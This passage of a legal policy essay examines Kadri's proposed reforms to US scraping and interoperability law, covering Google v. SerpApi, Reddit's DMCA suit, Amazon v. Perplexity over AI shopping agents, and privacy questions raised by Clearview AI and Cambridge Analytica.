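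Much of what ProAPIs allegedly scraped was public under Kadri's definition, because LinkedIn gives almost anyone an account. His amendment would have removed any CFAA claim over those pages, but not the contract claim. Because the case settled, no court had to decide whether the contract claim was valid.

### Copyright locks on public pages

Since 2025, platforms have relied more on section 1201 of the DMCA, which forbids bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work. Google used it in December 2025 against SerpApi, a company of about 42 people that collects Google's search results and sells them as data.

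The lock is SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025. When a query comes from an unfamiliar source, SearchGuard sends the browser a small test. A person's browser answers it without the person noticing, while most bots fail. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports Google's allegation that SerpApi disguised its queries as human ones and passed a solved test to browsers that had never taken it. The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Applying the minimum to Google's count of queries, SerpApi calculated a total of $7.06 trillion.

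Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the whole complaint on 20 July 2026. She ruled that SearchGuard does not protect a copyrighted work where search results contain nothing under copyright, and that Google may not bring that claim again. Some results include licensed images, but Google had not alleged that the owners of those images authorised SearchGuard. Google tried to fix this in an amended complaint in August, but the judge dismissed that too on 9 November and gave Google until 30 November to amend it. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that she did not declare SerpApi's scraping lawful. She had accepted that disguising bots as people can count as circumvention, and that a company can sue without owning the copyright.

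Reddit did better in New York, where it sued SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company, for allegedly bypassing SearchGuard to take Reddit posts from Google's results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge let most of the DMCA claims proceed. Perplexity and SerpApi argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to text that any person can read. The judge disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house only to its residents. The judge dismissed the state-law claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because copyright law preempted them.

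The two courts also differed over Reddit's licence to Google. The New York judge found it plausible that Reddit had authorised SearchGuard by requiring Google to protect its content. In November Gonzalez Rogers held that the licence, as Google described it, did not show that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. What each company pleaded may partly explain the difference, and neither ruling is final. Loeb & Loeb note that Reddit also relied on copyright in tens of thousands of its own posts and comments.

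If the New York reading prevails, it will undo much of Kadri's separation of code from law. He would let a platform use code to filter out bots, but the law would not penalize anyone for evading the filter. Under section 1201, evading it could bring federal liability if the page contains copyrighted text, as most web pages do. Someone collecting only prices or job titles would be safer, because copyright does not protect facts.

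To his credit, Kadri recognized that platforms could turn to the DMCA and trespass to chattels, and he wanted Congress to displace those laws. But he put that demand in his second reform, which is meant to protect services that connect to a platform. A researcher who copies public pages is not connecting a service to the platform. Kadri also accepted that contract and copyright law might give owners more control over how people use material behind a paywall.

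The first reform needs a similar protection for people who collect public information without harming the servers. This protection would be a much bigger change than amending the CFAA, because Congress would have to cancel contract terms that people had actually accepted.

### Have platforms retreated behind barriers?

Kadri doubted that his amendment would lead platforms to hide their pages. He argued that platforms that put up barriers would lose users and the profits they bring, annoy those who stayed, and create openings for competitors. Some platforms would also defeat their own purpose by closing their pages to the public.

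X tested part of this in mid-2023, when it began requiring people to log in to read posts and blamed scraping. It soon relaxed the rule for individual posts, which suggests that the drawbacks Kadri described are real. Google has kept its results open to people while making them much harder for machines to collect. It says it spent tens of thousands of staff hours and millions of dollars on SearchGuard. In September 2025 it also removed a setting that let a program fetch 100 results with one request, so fetching that many now takes ten requests.

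Kadri was therefore mostly right about barriers to people but wrong about barriers to bots. His reasons all concern how much barriers irritate users, and a test that the browser solves silently doesn't irritate them. He also did not foresee how much AI developers would pay for data. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for a licence, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). The licence bars Google from enabling others to extract the content and sell it. Reddit has a strong reason to keep bots out, since few companies will pay for posts that they can take for free.

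Congress has not passed the amendment, so none of this shows what it would do. Google's restrictions have created a market for SerpApi, which partly supports Kadri's point about competitors. Novaknown reports that SerpApi charges roughly $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches, compared with $5 for Google's own service, which is capped at 10,000 queries a day and closes in January 2027. Customers pay the higher price because Google will not sell them the volume they need.

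## The second and third reforms: interoperability and rules on the use of data

Kadri's first reform would protect hiQ, which copied pages that anyone could open, but it would not help a service that shows people their own Facebook feed. A personal feed sits behind a login and differs for each user, so the service has to enter the user's account. Even if the user agrees, Facebook can refuse and invoke the CFAA. Kadri therefore wants a second law that makes large platforms connect to outside services and protects services that connect without asking. Because the first two reforms would let more personal data move around, he wants a third law on how people collect and use it.

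### Services that need the user's account

In 2008 a start-up called Power Ventures let people use several social networks from a single page. Its users allowed it to log in to their accounts and collect their information. It promised $100 to anyone who signed up 100 friends, and used its access to users' Facebook accounts to message their friends about the offer. Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop, and sued when it continued.

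The Ninth Circuit ruled for Facebook in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). It accepted that users had arguably given Power Ventures permission at first, but held that Facebook's letter ended that permission. A user's consent therefore protected an outside service only until the platform objected.

Kadri thinks this veto protects companies that are already large. People join the network their friends use and seldom leave unless their friends leave too. A new service that works with the old network would let them switch without losing contact with those friends, so the old network has a reason to block it.

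His more attractive example is Gobo, which the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman introduced in 2017 while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Gobo also combined several feeds, but let people replace the platforms' ranking with their own rules. One slider changed the balance of men and women in the feed, and another brought in news from unfamiliar political sources. Gobo also showed users which posts their rules had hidden. Facebook gave Gobo access only to some posts from public pages and could withdraw even that. Zuckerman expected a lawsuit if Gobo ever displayed a user's Facebook feed, and said he was looking forward to it.

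He had MIT's lawyers behind him, and Kadri doubts that a start-up would take the same risk.

### The ACCESS Act and a shield

Kadri builds on the ACCESS Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in 2019. Under the bill, any platform that reached 100 million users a month would have had to give people copies of their own data, or send the data elsewhere if they asked, and to maintain technical interfaces that competitors could use. A user could appoint a custodian, an outside company that would manage her accounts on several platforms. Custodians would register with the Federal Trade Commission and meet ethics and security standards. A platform could charge reasonable fees for heavy use, but could block a custodian only for repeatedly facilitating fraud or other malicious activity.

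A platform that had to run an interface could still threaten legal action against the services that use it, so Kadri wants the new law to also override the CFAA, the DMCA and torts such as trespass to chattels when platforms use them against interoperability. Cory Doctorow, the writer who popularised the phrase "adversarial interoperability", would go further and give such services an absolute defence that also covers patents and terms of service.

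Under the bill, a custodian registers with the government and uses an interface that the platform built. The shield would instead protect adversarial services, which operate without asking anyone's permission. Kadri treats the two as one programme, and there is a good case for having both. A platform can comply grudgingly with the bill by building a poor interface, and the shield would let outsiders work around it.

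The 2019 bill expired when that Congress ended. The House Judiciary Committee approved a new version in June 2021, but the full House never voted on it, and later Senate versions also failed to become law.

Europe did legislate, through the Digital Markets Act, which has bound the largest platforms since March 2024. They must give users, and any service a user authorises, free and continuous access to the data the user has provided or generated. WhatsApp and Messenger must also connect with rival messaging apps on request. A European version of Gobo could therefore claim access to a user's own posts and activity on Facebook. Its claim to the posts of the user's friends, which make up most of a feed, would be weaker, because the Act does not require social networks to connect with each other as messaging apps must. The Act also has no general defence, like Kadri's shield, for services that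 connect without a platform's permission.

### Amazon and the shopping agent

The closest test of these ideas since 2021 has been a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an Assistant that can find and buy things on Amazon for a user who is logged in. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had agreed to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies settled terms, and had then changed course. Amazon sued in November.

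Amazon's argument succeeded at first, and on 9 March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. This applied the reasoning of *Power Ventures* to a new kind of software. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect.

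On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. According to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon through her own computer. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and they held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

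The court distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls the decision an important step, though short of the outright reversal some had hoped for. Both companies had the user's permission and had received a letter, but the court distinguished them by who reached the platform's computers. A feed reader that logs in from its own servers, as a website like Power Ventures would, probably still falls under the 2016 ruling, but there is a good argument that one running in the user's browser does not.

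That distinction is strange, since the user wants the same thing from both. Kadri's shield would protect both equally. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at how each company helps its users, and warns of inconsistent results and expensive defences.

Researchers may also benefit. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief opposing Amazon's reading of the law, welcomed the ruling as a win for independent journalism and research. The Ad Observatory's extension, which ran in volunteers' own browsers, is more like Comet than Power Ventures.

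The judges limited their holding to "access" under the CFAA on the facts before them and applied similar reasoning to California's computer-crime law. They left tort claims open and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

### Amazon's case for a veto

Amazon argues that a company offering to buy things from another business should identify itself and respect that business's decision whether to take part. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that Amazon, in asking the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, warned of "potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems and described website owners as "best positioned" to guard against them. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)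 reports that the court refused Amazon's request on 10 September.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Amazon then changed its approach. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a good deal, because the August ruling rests on a description of what happens on whose computer. The evening before filing, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, because Meta had declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon used a pop-up to tell Muse's users that an unauthorised agent broke the Conditions of Use they had accepted.

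Amazon's security complaints are that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, though Meta had said in advance that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Gobo offered people much the same thing as a benefit, because it let them get around a platform's choices about what to show them. On this point, Amazon's interests may well differ from its customers'.

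The ACCESS Act would have treated the two kinds of complaint differently. A custodian would have had to register and meet security standards, so the platform would know who was connecting, but the platform could not have refused access merely because it disliked the service. The bill was aimed at social networks such as Facebook and Pinterest and would probably not have covered Amazon's store, but its model still addresses most of Amazon's reasonable concerns. It also addresses technical blocks, which the August ruling cannot, because a platform that loses a CFAA case does not have to remove them.

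### Privacy rules that platforms escape

Platforms often defend their control over data as a way of protecting users. LinkedIn made this argument against hiQ, even though its own Recruiter product tracked members' profiles for paying customers. LinkedIn also let certain outside companies export members' names, employers and locations.

Kadri blames the structure of the CFAA. Liability under the law depends on whether the computer's owner consented, and a platform can always consent to its own use of its own servers. Two former Twitter employees looked into more than 6,000 accounts, and prosecutors accused them of spying on dissidents for Saudi Arabia but did not charge them under the CFAA. Kadri admits that he is guessing, but he thinks the reason may be that Twitter had authorised its staff to use the database.

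Kadri also describes how Facebook asked some users for their email passwords to "verify" their accounts, then took the contact books of around 1.5 million of them and used the contacts to improve its ad targeting. When he wrote, Facebook had apparently faced no legal consequences beyond an investigation by New York's attorney general.

This is a bad breach of trust, but it does not fully fit his explanation. The contacts were in email accounts, which other companies often run, so Facebook could not always consent on the owner's behalf. An email provider could have objected, as Facebook had objected to Power Ventures. The episode still shows that the CFAA leaves the decision to a company, and that the people whose contacts Facebook took have little say.

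Kadri suspects that the CFAA has also delayed real privacy law by giving the impression that rules already exist, though he concedes this is hard to prove.

### Clearview AI, and what a privacy law should do

If the CFAA no longer applied to public websites, people who scrape them for harmful purposes would also face one less legal restraint. Clearview AI had copied more than 3 billion photos from sites including Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to build a facial-recognition system, which it sold to hundreds of companies and police departments. An officer could upload a surveillance-camera picture of a person and learn their name and social media accounts.

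Many of those photos were already public, but Kadri argues that the harm comes from putting them together. He borrows the researcher danah boyd's comparison to a locker room, where everyone knows that other people are there, but staring at them while they dress is different. Facial recognition is dangerous when it works, because people can no longer pass unnoticed, and when it fails, because suspicion falls on the wrong person.

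He sets several conditions for a federal privacy law:

- It should apply to what platforms do with their own users' data. He calls this the most crucial point.
- It should identify the particular harms that come from collecting and combining data, since platforms invoke privacy even where little is at stake.
- It should deal with data collection as a whole, where the CFAA offers only a piecemeal remedy.
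- It should not impose costs that only the largest companies can bear.
- It should encourage platforms to build spaces that are private in practice, with real technical barriers in place of a line in the terms of service.

Kadri asks for a "comprehensive" law in one place and "targeted laws" in another. A statute could be broad in whom it covers and specific about what it forbids, but he does not draft one.

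### The friends who did not consent

In *Storming Zuckerberg's Castle*, the law professor Anupam Chander agrees with much of Kadri's argument but thinks the limits of a platform's power will be hard to set. He brings up the $100 promotion to show what competition between networks might look like. A user can give a service access to her own account, but her friends never agreed to receive its advertising.

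Cambridge Analytica raises the same problem on a larger scale. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered a Facebook app that collected information about its users, some 250,000 to 270,000 people, and their Facebook friends. Kogan passed it to a company linked to Cambridge Analytica, which tried to use it to target advertising in the 2016 presidential election. This broke Facebook's rules, and Facebook demanded in 2015 that everyone involved delete the data, but copies survived. Facebook later paid $5 billion to settle with the Federal Trade Commission. Chander suggests that since the settlement, platforms have had a reason to be cautious beyond avoiding embarrassment.

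Kadri could reply that the scandal is poor evidence that gatekeepers protect people, because Facebook was an active gatekeeper throughout. The app ran on Facebook's own platform, and the company failed to enforce its rules. That seems right, but it doesn't address the point about friends, which applies to any service that reads a feed. The second reform needs a rule for other people's data, perhaps one that lets a service show friends' posts to the user but forbids it to keep the posts or contact the friends.

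Chander's other objection is that sharing required by American law might break European law, because a large platform holds data about people in many countries. A draft American bill on access for researchers would have protected platforms from lawsuits over data they had to release, but Congress cannot grant immunity from foreign courts. A platform might also have to collect its users' nationalities to know which law applies. India proposed making big technology companies share data with smaller firms, but dropped the idea after businesses raised concerns about their property and civil society groups raised concerns about privacy. Kadri says little about any of these problems. Congress could limit the duty to share data to users in the United States, but their feeds contain posts from friends abroad.

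### Does scraping conflict with privacy itself?

Privacy laws commonly require companies to be open about collecting data, obtain consent, collect only what they need and use it only for a stated purpose. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping personal data violates nearly all of these principles, and that scrapers have escaped scrutiny by treating public data as free to take. They accept that scraping makes web search, archives and scientific research possible.

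Kadri can welcome most of this as an argument for his third reform, but a law built on those principles would forbid much of what the first reform allows. HiQ did not ask LinkedIn's members before predicting which of them a competitor might poach, and a researcher who collects a million posts cannot ask every author. Kadri's emphasis on particular harms would leave such work legal unless somebody could show what damage it did, whereas a law based on consent would forbid it unless Congress wrote an exception. Congress could fairly easily write one for research, but a commercial scraper like hiQ would be much harder to accommodate.

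Benjamin Sobel's *A New Common Law of Web Scraping* (2021) considers what people lose in the meantime. The public learned about Clearview just months after the Ninth Circuit's first hiQ ruling, and Sobel points out that before that ruling, the CFAA would have looked like the surest way to act against the company. He finds that older claims in property, contract and tort offer little help to the people in the photos Clearview scraped. He proposes a new tort, bad-faith breach of terms of service, which would let users themselves sue over gross invasions of privacy.

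Sobel is right that narrowing the CFAA takes away a legal tool against scrapers, but it was mostly a tool for the platforms. They had it while Clearview was gathering its photos, and it did not prevent the collection. Illinois's statute on biometric data, a narrower law, proved more useful. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under it, and in a May 2022 settlement Clearview agreed not to sell its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the country.

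### If the first reform comes alone

Kadri writes that each reform has some merit alone but that only the three together address his concerns. In the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, something close to the first reform has existed since 2022 for pages that don't require a login, but the third has not followed.

In that situation a company like Clearview has less to fear from federal law, while platforms go on using their own data much as before. People's protection depends on where they live, because some states have strong privacy laws and others have very little. But most of this problem existed before the first reform, when a person in one of Clearview's photos had to hope that Facebook would choose to sue. Narrowing the CFAA without passing a privacy law removes that unreliable protection but dependably protects researchers and journalists. This is probably a good trade,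 though a worse one for people whom somebody wants to track.

As of 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive privacy law. It came closest with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee approved 53 to 2 in July 2022 but the full House never took up. A successor bill stalled in 2024 when the committee cancelled its vote.

The 2022 bill would have met Kadri's most important condition, since it limited what platforms could do with their own users' data, and it put heavier duties on large companies than on small ones. But it exempted most publicly available information, including pages that anyone could reach by logging in or paying a fee. This is almost exactly the information that Kadri's first reform would open to scrapers. The exemption did not cover biometric information, so the bill could have applied to Clearview's face database, but it would not have covered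 most of the job titles and work histories that hiQ collected.
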